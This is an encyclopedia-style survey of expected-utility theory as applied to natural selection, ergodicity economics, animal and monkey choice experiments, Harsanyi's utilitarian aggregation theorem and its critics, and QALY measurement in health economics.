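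The variable type loses because populations grow by multiplication. Its long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of its yearly numbers, √(3 × 1) = 1.73, which is the constant yearly factor that would produce the same growth. Taking logarithms shows this, because it turns the product into a sum. Over many years, the average of the yearly logarithms almost certainly approaches ½ ln 3 + ½ ln 1 = 0.55 for the variable type. For the steady type it is ln 1.9 = 0.64, so the steady type takes over.

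Averaged over every possible sequence of 100 years, the variable type's population ends up about 170 times as large as the steady type's. This higher average comes from a few very lucky runs of weather. The variable type needs at least 59 good years to finish ahead, and the chance of that is about 4%.

If each animal's luck is independent, the result reverses. Suppose each variable animal has its own even chance of leaving 3 offspring or 1, depending on whether it meets a predator. In a large population, about half of them do well every year, and the type doubles. After ten years it has multiplied by 1,024, compared with 613 for the steady type.

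In 1977 the biologist John Gillespie estimated how far variation in number of offspring reduces a type's fitness. In a population of fairly constant size, shared risk reduces fitness by about half the variance. Independent risk reduces it by the variance divided by the size of the population, which is negligible when the population is large.

### A gamble that nobody should want

In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, the economist Arthur Robson (1996) used this difference to show that natural selection can favour a gamble that is plainly worse for the individual who takes it. In his example, as Okasha retells it, everyone who takes the first gamble shares one coin toss, and they all leave 9 offspring or all leave 1. Everyone who takes the second, which selection favours, tosses a separate coin and leaves 8.5 offspring or 1.

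An individual who cares only about how many offspring she has should take the first gamble, which has the same odds as the second but a better top prize (9 offspring instead of 8.5). But a type that takes the first gamble grows by a factor of √(9 × 1) = 3 per generation, while a type that takes the second grows by a factor of (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75. Anyone who satisfies the independence axiom and prefers more offspring to fewer would never choose the second gamble, so no utility function of her own offspring can explain choosing it.

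Expected utility does fit when risk is either entirely independent between individuals or entirely shared. If it is independent, selection favours individuals who maximise their expected number of offspring. If it is shared, selection favours those who maximise the expected logarithm of that number. Sinn (2003), in *Weber’s Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offered a proof that a population with any other preference almost certainly dwindles to nothing relative to one with logarithmic utility. Okasha points out that this holds only when the risk is entirely shared, which is unusual.

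Selection can also favour choosing at random. Suppose animals that feed in a valley leave 4 offspring in wet years and none in dry years, and the reverse is true on a hill. A type that always feeds in the valley dies out in the first dry year. If each animal tosses a coin to decide where to feed, the type doubles every year. But when wet and dry years are equally likely, the valley, the hill and the coin toss all give a single animal the same even chance of 4 offspring or none. By the independence axiom, the coin toss can't be better than both the valley and the hill.

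If 60% of years are wet, the most successful type sends 60% of its members to the valley and the other 40% to the hill, where they are betting on the less likely weather. *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989) describes such bets as adaptive and suggests that the classical standard of rationality may be incorrect or incomplete as a result. That conclusion follows only if a rational animal should want its type to become common. Animals on the hill leave fewer offspring on average than those in the valley, so it is hard to see why preferring the valley would be irrational for any of them.

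Robson's result also depends on when animals breed. In 2013 Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes considered a population in which animals of any age can give birth at any moment. Because newborns start to reproduce at once, growth rates average out over time, and shared risk is no worse than independent risk. Robson and Larry Samuelson showed in 2019 that the difference generally returns if fertility or mortality depends on age, as it does in any species whose young take time to mature. Independent risk is then usually better, though not always.

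### Is selection closer to the rival theories?

Okasha argues that natural selection resembles the rivals of expected-utility theory more than the theory itself. Allais thought a prudent person would consider the spread of her utilities as well as their average, whereas expected-utility theory allows only the average to matter. Biologists can count offspring whether or not there is any risk, so they can distinguish a diminishing return on food from a penalty for variable reproduction.

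He also points to a formula that the biologist John McNamara published in 1995. It shows that selection favours whatever maximises a weighted average of offspring numbers, but the weights are not the probabilities. The weight of a good or bad year is its probability divided by the population's average number of offspring in such a year, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

We can apply this to the steady and variable animals with shared luck. A type can do slightly better than the steady one if about 19% of its members, picked at random each year, play the variable strategy. Such a population averages 2.11 offspring in good years and 1.73 in bad ones, so good years get a weight of 0.45 and bad years 0.55. The steady strategy then scores 1.9, and so does the variable one (0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 1). Neither has an advantage, so the mixture persists.

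These weights resemble those in rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, but they depend on how the rest of the population is doing, not on how a gamble's outcomes rank. An animal that thrives when all the others struggle would give extra weight to its *best* outcome. Okasha accepts that nobody has yet shown whether evolution could have produced the particular behaviour that prospect theory describes.

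He also cites experiments in which John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green found that rats violate the independence axiom in much the same way as people. This suggests that the violations may have a common evolutionary origin, but it doesn't show that shared risk is the reason for them, since rats and people might both find small differences in probability hard to judge.

In 2001 Philip Curry, building on work by the biologist Alan Grafen, restored expected utility by dividing the animal's number of offspring by the population average instead of dividing the probabilities. The weights are then the true probabilities again, and selection favours animals that maximise their expected *relative* number of offspring. Having 9 offspring when everyone else has 9 and having 9 when others have 5 are then different outcomes. As with Maurice's two ways of staying at home, whether the choices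 satisfy the axioms depends on what we count as the same outcome.

Okasha grants this in principle but doubts that evolution could achieve it, because an animal would have to keep track of everyone else's offspring. He thinks selection is more likely to produce creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and so sometimes violate expected-utility theory.

In 2024, Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested people for traces of an aversion to shared risk (described in Robson and Robalino 2025, *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*). Each subject stacked up to 50 boxes on a screen before a laser fired at a random height. She earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes, but people on their own stacked 19.5 on average.

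Subjects stacked fewer items when the same laser also decided the earnings of 30 other people. In another version, a subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so she tended to win when others lost, and the extra caution disappeared. If people cared only about their own earnings, as economists usually assume, the other 30 should have made no difference. But the effect was small. On a scale where 1 means indifference to risk, using one laser for the whole group lowered the average from about 0.74 to 0.73. People who like to do better than those around them would choose the same way, whether or not shared risk gave them that preference.

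### Why fitness and utility come apart

Selection rewards offspring, but Robson and Robalino explain why it would work badly for people to want nothing else. Suppose two ways of life each produce either one or two offspring, and the probability of two is 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. Someone who tries each once, keeps the one that did better and breaks ties at random will pick the worse option a third of the time. An inherited taste for the better option avoids this mistake because it reflects the experience of many generations.

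An animal can't inherit knowledge of which hillside has berries this week, but it can learn this. Robson (2001), in *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?*, showed that individuals with a suitable built-in utility function can adapt quickly to gambles whose odds they don't know. On this account, utility attaches to things, such as food, that led to offspring in the past. When conditions change, getting more of those things may no longer lead to more offspring, as with sugar for people who have unlimited access to it.

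Schulz thinks a deeper difference lies in what we can compare. Prairie dogs cope with extreme temperatures by digging tunnels rather than by becoming hardier. A biologist can compare the fitness of a thin-coated animal before and after the tunnels exist, because both numbers measure a tendency to have offspring. But if someone who can't afford a new car learns to prefer her old one, the theory gives no meaning to the claim that her utility increased, because her old and new preferences each have their own von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, with its own zero and unit.

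He concludes that we can treat fitness and utility as interchangeable only if they rank the options in the same way and the small improvements that selection makes lead to the best option overall. If more than one set of preferences is involved, we also need a reason to compare utilities across them. This condition often matters in evolutionary arguments, which are usually about competition between individuals with different preferences.

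### The same arithmetic with money

Reinvested money also grows by multiplication. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, considers a coin toss that increases your wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. On average you gain 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you keep playing, you will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Someone who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds ends up with about $13,000 on average, while the typical player, with 50 heads, is left with 52 cents.

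Peters, a physicist, calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. He accuses economists of assuming that wealth is always ergodic, which he calls "a pernicious error", and of then inventing a psychology of risk aversion to explain why people refuse such bets. In his view, people should maximise the growth rate of their wealth. That means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when bets multiply wealth, as here, and the average gain when bets add or subtract fixed sums. Someone with this single aim may therefore look more timid when bets multiply wealth.

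Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected-utility theory makes no assumption about time. It deals with choices between lotteries, which a person might face only once. An expected utility is only a score for ranking lotteries, and nobody has to receive it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from preferences, without averaging over time or people. Peters's objection that an average over outcomes makes sense only if people can share with copies of themselves in parallel universes therefore does not apply. A person with logarithmic utility turns down Peters's bet, so refusing it is consistent with the theory.

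Doctor and colleagues also argue that the growth rate can be a terrible guide. Suppose you have $10,000 and face three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides your wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving you with less than a cent. The second multiplies your wealth by ten each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance that you lose practically everything. You would have a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. If the rare loss is extreme enough, the second process has the lower average growth rate, yet almost everyone would choose it.

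Peters could answer that the second process eventually ruins everybody. But the example has only three rounds, and the growth rate matters because of what happens over very many rounds. A logarithmic utility function gives the same strange advice here, but expected-utility theory doesn't require anyone to have one.

The two sides also disagree about an experiment in Copenhagen that Peters presents as a test between the theories. Each person made 312 choices between bets on fixed sums and 312 between bets on fractions of wealth. People were more cautious about the fractions, as he would predict. But Doctor and colleagues note that the experimenters randomly picked only ten rounds from each set and paid people the final result, so people did not keep the sums from any one round. They had to guess how a choice would affect the final payment. That was harder for bets on fractions of wealth, which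 could by itself have made people more cautious.

Peters's arithmetic is the same as for the steady and variable animals, but applying it to money needs more support. Types of animal whose numbers grow slowly become rare whether or not any animal cares about growth, whereas people choose bets for their own reasons and may want to spend the money along the way.

### Hungry birds

The best-known biological theory of risk-taking by individual animals concerns survival rather than growth over generations. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food by dusk to live through a winter night. If one patch yields 11 or 13 units with even chances, and another yields 4 or 20, the bird should choose the first because it will survive either way. If the patches instead yield 7 or 9 and 0 or 16, only the second gives it a chance of surviving. Under the energy-budget rule, which David Stephens formalised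 in 1981, an animal should avoid variation if the average yield is enough to survive on and seek it if not.

Autzen (2023), in *The two faces of risk*, observes that a bird with too little food seeks risk in the economist's sense, because it prefers the more variable payoff, but avoids risk in the everyday sense, because it minimises its chance of dying. Its choice maximises expected utility if survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. A desperate manager who gambles to save her company is in a similar position.

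In 1980, Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, chose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. Birds getting enough food to meet their daily needs preferred the fixed number, and birds getting too little preferred the variable one.

Later experiments gave the rule less support. Autzen reports that a 2013 review by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden found that most studies did not show the predicted switch. The rule assumes that animals know the odds, and Kacelnik and El Mouden recommended instead studying how animals learn about uncertain food.

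The energy-budget rule may also be too simple. McNamara and colleagues showed in 1991 that breeding can change the best choice. An animal with large reserves should sometimes gamble on reaching the level it needs to breed, because something other than starvation may kill it before it breeds. More recent models work out the best choice for each combination of reserves, time of day and season. They are more realistic but harder to test, because they allow many more patterns of behaviour. The rule's failure therefore counts against one account of what birds gain from food, but it does not show that birds violate the axioms, since a different utility function might fit their choices.

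### Juice, monkeys and dopamine

Researchers in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory at Cambridge have tested the axioms more directly. In 2021 Simone Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues gave monkeys choices between a middling reward and gambles on a better and a worse one. The monkeys switched to the gamble as the chance of the better reward rose, as the continuity axiom requires. In 2022 Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues tested the independence axiom with versions of Allais's two effects adapted for monkeys. The monkeys seldom reversed their preferences outright, but they often changed how frequently they chose each option, and a model with weighted probabilities described their choices better than expected utility did.

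Monkeys can make thousands of such choices for real rewards, which is an advantage over studies that ask people a few hypothetical questions. But the animals learn the odds through long training, so we can't be sure they would choose the same way in the wild.

The same laboratory had already looked for utility in the brain. In 2014 William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Schultz offered two monkeys gambles on fruit juice and, for each gamble, found the guaranteed amount of juice that a monkey considered equally good. Robson and Robalino describe the resulting utility curves as S-shaped, convex for small amounts of juice and concave for large ones. The curves also predicted choices between new gambles.

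The researchers then recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning. These neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected. Their response grew with the utility the extra juice added, so the same extra amount produced a larger response where the curve was steep than where it was flat. The responses also followed the curve when juice arrived unexpectedly and the monkey had no choice to make.

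A realist about utility needs this kind of measurement, made without any gamble, for cases like that of the woman who hates gambling. But the evidence comes from only two monkeys, and a match between firing and choices doesn't prove that the firing causes the choices. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether dopamine mainly serves learning or reflects how much an animal wants something.

Some economists think such findings are irrelevant to their models. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economic models predict choices, not brain activity, so brain data can neither support nor refute them. If the dopamine neurons had responded to the amount of juice instead of its utility, the same curve would have fitted the monkeys' choices just as well.

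That is true of an as-if model, but brain data can suggest new models that predict different choices. Robson and Robalino give an example. Neurons are noisy, so suppose an animal can only tell whether a reward is above or below some threshold. It has to guess between two rewards on the same side. It makes the fewest mistakes if the threshold is at the median of the rewards it usually meets, and it then picks the worse reward a quarter of the time. With nine thresholds, the best arrangement puts a tenth of the usual rewards in each interval, and the error rate falls to one in 20.

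A utility scale built this way is steepest where rewards are most common, and it shifts when the usual rewards change. The model therefore predicts that a person will choose differently between the same options after getting used to larger or smaller rewards. Economists can test this prediction without measuring anything in the brain. If it is true, the utilities they measure in one setting may not apply in another.

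## Can choices between gambles measure the good of a society?

Biologists can add up the offspring of different animals, but adding different people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is harder because each person's scale has its own zero and unit. Yet in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi used the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to argue that the good of a society is the sum of its members' utilities. This looked like a proof of utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks states of affairs by everyone's total well-being. Jeremy Bentham had told readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person, but the philosopher Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never explained why one should add them.

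### Why the sum?

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms, and that society's preferences do too. By society's preferences we can understand a ranking of lotteries from an impartial point of view. He also assumed that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent as well, which economists call Pareto indifference. It follows that the social utility of an outcome x is

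W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities and the other letters are fixed numbers. We can choose positive weights if society also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody likes less.

Suppose Ann and Bob are the only members, and write (1, 0) for an outcome that gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob a utility of 0. A coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives each of them an expected utility of ½. So does a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both people are indifferent between the two tosses, so society must be indifferent too. Since society also maximises expected utility,

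½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1).

If we set W(0, 0) at 0, then W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), so there is no bonus for equality. The weights are fixed for a similar reason. Ann finds a certain utility of 0.3 as good as a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of 0. If Bob gets 0 either way, society must agree with her, so W(0.3, 0) is 0.3 times W(1, 0).

Anyone who departs from the sum has to give something up. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, considers a rule that gives the worse-off person a weight of ¾ and the better-off person a weight of ¼. Under this rule, (3, 3) scores 3, while (8, 0) and (0, 8) both score 2. But Ann and Bob would each prefer a coin toss between (8, 0) and (0, 8) to a certain (3, 3), because the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 4. Society must either overrule them both or choose a lottery that is certain to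 produce a result the rule scores lower.

The conclusion still roughly holds if the assumptions are slightly wrong. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when a society violates the Pareto condition only a little, its ranking is close to a weighted sum.

However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose society gives Ann a weight of 2 and Bob a weight of 1. If we double all of Ann's utilities, which the theory permits, we can give both people a weight of 1 and society's ranking stays the same. Equal weights therefore mean equal treatment only if we already know that a unit on Ann's scale matters as much as a unit on Bob's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also makes this point and proposes combining people's choices instead of their utilities, which requires no common scale.

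### The observer who might be anyone

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953, and it does yield equal weights. He distinguished people's personal preferences, which favour themselves and their families, from their moral preferences, which give everyone's interests the same weight (Heath 1988, *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*). To find the moral preferences, he imagined an observer who chooses between societies and has an equal chance of taking each member's place, including that member's tastes.

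This observer treats a society as a lottery. A society whose three members have utilities of 9, 6 and 0 gives her an expected utility of 5, so she prefers it to one in which all three have 4. If she obeys the axioms, she ranks societies by average utility, which gives the same order as ranking them by total utility when the population is fixed. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's view that this follows "without any additional ethical postulates".

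But the observer has to compare being Ann with being Bob. She ranks gambles on Ann's life as Ann does and gambles on Bob's life as Bob does, but these rankings don't determine how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Bob's. Ann's and Bob's own choices can't determine it either, because neither ever faces a gamble on becoming the other. Harsanyi argued that fully rational observers would all make the same comparisons, but McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) note in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* that this argument has been heavily criticized. Equal chances of being Ann or Bob give their utilities equal weight only after somebody has judged how the two scales compare.

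### Is a coin toss fairer?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the theorem with an example like this. Ann and Bob both need the only dose of a medicine, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to Ann produces a total of 1, and so does tossing a coin for it, whichever way the coin lands. If both people count the same, the theorem therefore implies that the two options are equally good. Yet tossing the coin seems fairer, because it gives Bob a chance.

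Diamond accepted the axioms for individuals but rejected independence for society. If society is indifferent between giving the medicine to Ann and giving it to Bob, independence implies that no lottery between the two can be better than either. That is reasonable for a guest who will end up with either tea or milk, but less obviously so for a society, where the person who goes without the medicine may care whether she had a chance of getting it.

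McCarthy and colleagues set this objection beside another one, using three policies:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Both live well | Both live badly |
| Fair toss | Ann lives well, Bob badly | Bob lives well, Ann badly |
| No chance for Bob | Ann lives well, Bob badly | Ann lives well, Bob badly |

With equal weights, all three policies are equally good. Diamond prefers the fair toss to giving Bob no chance. Other egalitarians prefer shared luck to the fair toss, because then nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. This second preference violates Pareto indifference rather than independence, because Ann and Bob each face the same odds under both policies.

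A defender of the theorem can reply to Diamond that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome. Losing the medicine in a fair toss and losing it because nobody considered you are different outcomes, just as Maurice had two ways of staying at home. Suppose the second gives Bob a utility of −0.1 rather than 0. Giving the medicine directly to Ann then produces a total of 0.9 and the toss produces 1, so society can prefer the toss without violating any axiom.

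The defender still has to explain where the −0.1 comes from. If we infer it from Bob's preferences, the reply fails whenever Bob doesn't mind how he was treated. If unfairness is bad without being bad for anyone, two outcomes can be equally good for both people while society prefers one, which violates the Pareto condition. The defender therefore has to count fair treatment as part of Bob's good whether or not he cares about it. She also needs society to rank impossible lotteries, such as one in which Ann is certain to get the medicine by winning a fair toss.

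Egalitarians can use the same device. They can hold that being worse off than others is itself bad for a person, and so assign her a lower utility. The theorem still holds, but it loses much of its interest because it no longer counts against people who care about equality.

### Are these utilities welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen, in the 1970s, and John Weymark, in 1991, objected that even if all of Harsanyi's assumptions are true, a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of welfare. This is because, on the constructivist reading, those utilities only represent preferences.

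Suppose we had a separate measure of welfare, and everyone's utility was its square root. A person would then find 4 units of welfare exactly as good as an even chance of 16 or nothing, because √4 is halfway between √16 and 0. Now compare two ways of distributing welfare between Ann and Bob:

| Ann's and Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |

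Bentham would choose the first, but the second has the larger sum of utilities. A society that maximises this sum gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Many opponents of utilitarianism want this, so they could accept everything Harsanyi proved.

According to Greaves, Harsanyi never grasped the point. He answered that if we use these utilities to represent people's interests when choosing policies, refusing to call them welfare is a "camouflage operation". He also argued, in a passage that Heath quotes, that they show how important people's goals are to them. Someone who would take large personal and financial risks to go to university clearly cares a lot about it. Her willingness to take those risks is fair evidence of how much she cares, but if another person hates gambling, that person's utilities would understate how much going to university matters to them.

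John Broome doubts that we have a clear idea of how much better one thing is than another, even when we know which is better. If he is right, there may be no independent scale of welfare that utility could fail to match.

Greaves develops this into a defence of Harsanyi. She imagines people storing cube-shaped packages, one of whom asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to width, the area of a face or volume. In her view, the word "well-being" was similarly indefinite before the 1940s. Harsanyi picked one of the meanings it already allowed and showed that, on this meaning, a weighted form of utilitarianism follows from his assumptions. On her account, the dispute with Sen and Weymark is about how to use the word "well-being".

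She admits that the critics would be right if "well-being" definitely referred to some other scale. One candidate is the number of distinguishable steps in happiness between two states. But there might be many more steps between two happy states than between two miserable ones, even when we would judge the two gaps equal, so the count may be a poor guide to what matters.

The square-root example therefore depends on what the 16 and the 5 stand for. If they count steps in happiness, the two totals really conflict. If nobody can explain what they measure, we have no reason to think the sum of utilities is wrong.

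A practical difficulty remains, whatever we call the utilities. Suppose Ann is cautious about gambles, with utility proportional to the square root of her welfare, while Bob's utility is proportional to his welfare. We scale both utilities to run from 0 to 1 as welfare goes from 0 to 16. If we divide 16 units of welfare between them, the sum of utilities is highest when Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 12. If Bob were as cautious as Ann, they would get 8 each. Ann gets less than Bob because she is more cautious about gambles, even though the division involves no gamble.

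Greaves can avoid this result because she ranks lotteries by how good they are for Ann, which may not be how Ann ranks them. But then we can't find Ann's utilities by watching her choose. Harsanyi faced a similar problem because he wanted to ignore preferences that result from carelessness or strong excitement. Heath objects that the observer would need standards of her own to pick out people's "true" preferences, even though she was supposed to adopt theirs.

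### What survives if we drop an axiom?

McCarthy and colleagues asked how much of Harsanyi's view remains without the axioms of expected utility. They start with a single ranking of individual prospects, which specifies whether one set of chances is at least as good for Ann as another is for Bob. They make three assumptions about society. First, two policies are equally good if each person faces the same chances under both. Second, if policies guarantee that everyone ends up equally well off, society ranks them as an individual would rank her own chances. Third, a lottery stays equally good if people swap places in one of its branches.

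We can apply these assumptions to the policy that gives Bob no chance. Swapping Ann and Bob's places on tails turns it into the fair toss, which is equally good. The fair toss gives each of them an even chance of living well, as shared luck does, so those two policies are equally good too. Society ranks shared luck as an individual would, so a distribution is exactly as good as an equal chance of being each person in it. Harsanyi had to assume that an observer with such a chance was the right judge, but here that follows from the three assumptions. Diamond would reject the swap because it gives Bob a chance he lacked before. Dropping independence isn't enough to accommodate his view.

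What may not survive is the sum. If individuals satisfy independence, total expected utility comes back. If they follow rank-dependent utility instead, society's ranking changes as well. McCarthy and colleagues give an example with four people, in which an individual squares the probability of getting at least a given amount:

| Distribution | Utilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
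| B | 5, 0, 1, 1 | 0.81 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.31 |

Society prefers A to B but D to C, although the last two people get the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. This is Allais's pattern, with people in place of lottery tickets. An egalitarian might defend it by pointing out that only A is perfectly equal. If individuals cared only about the worst that could happen to them, society would care only about its worst-off member. In fact, every ranking of riskless distributions that treats people alike is compatible with the three assumptions.

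Preferences also need not be complete. If several utility functions have an equal claim to represent an individual's good, one policy is at least as good as another when its expected total is at least as high on all of them. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) characterises further rules for combining incomplete preferences. These rules secure forms of unanimity that earlier ones did not account for.

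### Caution behind the veil

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, puts the cautious chooser from her theory of rational choice in the observer's position. The title refers to the philosopher John Rawls, who also imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing who they would be. In one of her examples, a policy gives 20% of people a utility of 1, 50% a utility of 4, 29% a utility of 6 and 1% a utility of 7. The average is 4.01, so Harsanyi's observer prefers this policy to one that gives everyone 4. Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assign probabilities, and said they should choose the policy with the best minimum, which is the equal one. An observer who squares the probabilities scores the unequal policy at only 3.10, so she agrees with Rawls. But if the top 80% all had 8, she would score it at 5.48 and choose it, while Rawls's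 rule would still select the equal one.

Since rational people can differ in how cautious they are, Buchak needs a reason to make the observer cautious. She asks what you should do for an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would ease a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. You might risk the heat on yourself, but you should give him the ice unless you know that he would take the risk. She concludes that when we choose for strangers, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The example supports some caution but less clearly supports that much, and she allows that someone might defend a milder version.

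Nebel objects that her observer will sometimes choose what everyone would reject. Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 and gives Bob 0 or 8 depending on a coin toss, while another gives Ann 10.5 and Bob 2.5 for certain. If Bob and the observer both square probabilities, Bob values the coin toss at 2, so he and Ann both prefer the second policy. But the observer has only a one-in-four chance of being Bob and getting nothing, so she scores the first policy at 5 and the second at 4.5, and chooses the first.

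She may also choose a policy that is certain to produce a worse distribution. In an example adapted from McCarthy and colleagues, she scores (1, 5) and (0, 8) at 2 each, but a coin toss between them at only 1.75. She would therefore rather give both people 1.9 for certain than toss the coin, even though she considers either result of the toss better. She can answer, as with the earlier objection to Buchak's theory, that one should evaluate a plan as a whole, but that answer is harder to give to Ann and Bob, who have to live with the result.

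Weighting the ranks differently would not remove the problem. McCarthy and colleagues proved that if a society allows people to swap places in one branch of a lottery, and always respects a strong form of the Pareto principle, it must satisfy a version of independence, which leads back to the sum of utilities.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to Harsanyi and Buchak's shared assumption that someone behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone in society. To work out her chance of belonging to the poorest class, she must know how large that class would be under each principle she is considering. Weithman thinks it implausible that anyone could know this for a society's basic principles. Buchak had argued in 2023 that such knowledge would not make people less impartial, but Weithman replies that the choice of basic principles should reflect more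 demanding moral ideals, which rule out using that knowledge. His objection has less force when equal chances are used to compare two tax rates, since economists can often estimate how many people would gain or lose.

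## Can choices between gambles measure health?

A health service that can afford a cancer drug or a migraine drug, but not both, has to compare longer lives with better ones. Counting only years of life would assign no value to the migraine drug. Health economists wanted a scale on which a year in poor health is worth some fraction of a year in good health, and they took the method for finding the fractions from von Neumann and Morgenstern.

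A woman has severe asthma that will last for the rest of her life. A treatment would restore her to full health with probability p and otherwise kill her at once. An interviewer varies p until she finds the treatment and the asthma equally good. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the treatment has an expected utility of p, so living with asthma must have a utility of p too. Health economists call this method the standard gamble. It works like the tickets in the proof of the theorem, with full health as the best prize and death as the worst.

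If she is indifferent when p is 70%, her asthma has a utility of 0.7. Economists multiply this utility by the number of years she lives with asthma to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years with asthma count as seven QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. A drug that gives her two more years with asthma adds 1.4 QALYs, and so does one that raises her utility from 0.7 to 0.84 for ten years. The term dates from the early 1970s, and *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* traces the first proposal to use QALYs in cost-effectiveness analysis to 1977.

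### When do ten years at 0.7 count as seven?

The gamble compares ten years of asthma with a chance of ten healthy years, so it doesn't measure how ten years of asthma compare with seven healthy ones. Suppose the woman's utility for T healthy years is the square root of T, and asthma multiplies it by 0.7. She will still answer 70% in the standard gamble. But ten years with asthma have a utility of 0.7 × √10 ≈ 2.21, the same as 4.9 healthy years rather than seven.

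Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, worked out what the multiplication requires, with heart and kidney disease in mind. Three conditions are enough if the patient also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- Her preferences between gambles on length of life don't depend on her state of health, and her preferences between gambles on health don't depend on how long she will live.
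- If she would give up three of her last ten years to be cured, she would give up six of her last twenty.
- She is risk-neutral about years of life, so that ten years for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of five or fifteen.

*Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* (Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson, 1997) showed that the QALY formula requires little more than risk neutrality over years of life. If a patient is risk-neutral in every state of health, a graph of her utility against years T in any state Q is a straight line, C(Q) + V(Q) × T. When she has no time left to live, her state of health makes no difference, so all the lines start from the same point. Setting that point at zero leaves V(Q) × T, the formula for QALYs. The other conditions for the formula then follow.

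Most people fail the test of risk neutrality. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded from earlier experiments that QALYs can at best be an approximation. In a later experiment, reported in *QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019), 70 of 97 students valued additional years of life progressively less, 25 valued them progressively more, and only two valued them all equally.

Other findings seem more favorable to QALYs but give them little support. van der Pol and Roux, in *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, found that people gave up a constant proportion of their remaining years for a cure. The woman with the square-root utility would also give up a constant proportion, 51%. Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein reported that people's stated preferences appeared consistent with the formula in their paper, but that formula is more general than the QALY formula and allows for caution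 about length of life.

Economists can improve the fit by giving later years less weight than earlier ones. Someone who is risk-neutral about these discounted years is risk-averse about actual years, as most people are. This keeps the simple multiplication but assumes that the same discount rate applies to everyone.

### Patients who feared the operation

A patient's reluctance to risk years of life can change which treatment they should have. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy but carried an immediate risk of death, which the patients were very reluctant to take. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, radiotherapy looked better for several patients.

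An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one patient in ten dies during surgery and the rest live for six years, while radiotherapy gives everyone five years. Surgery gives longer average survival, at 5.4 years. But for a patient whose utility is the square root of her remaining years, the expected utility is 0.9 × √6 = 2.20 for surgery and √5 = 2.24 for radiotherapy. A surgeon who compares only average survival would recommend the wrong treatment for her.

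McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) applied the same approach to cancer of the larynx, for which radiotherapy gives a lower chance of survival than surgery but preserves normal or nearly normal speech. They questioned 12 firefighters and 25 executives, all healthy, and calculated that about a fifth of them would choose radiotherapy to keep their voices.

These studies use expected utility to aid decisions. The patient states her preferences between simple gambles, and the doctor works out what they imply for a complicated choice. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982) called the lung-cancer study an important demonstration, but argued that researchers had problems to solve before doctors used such methods widely.

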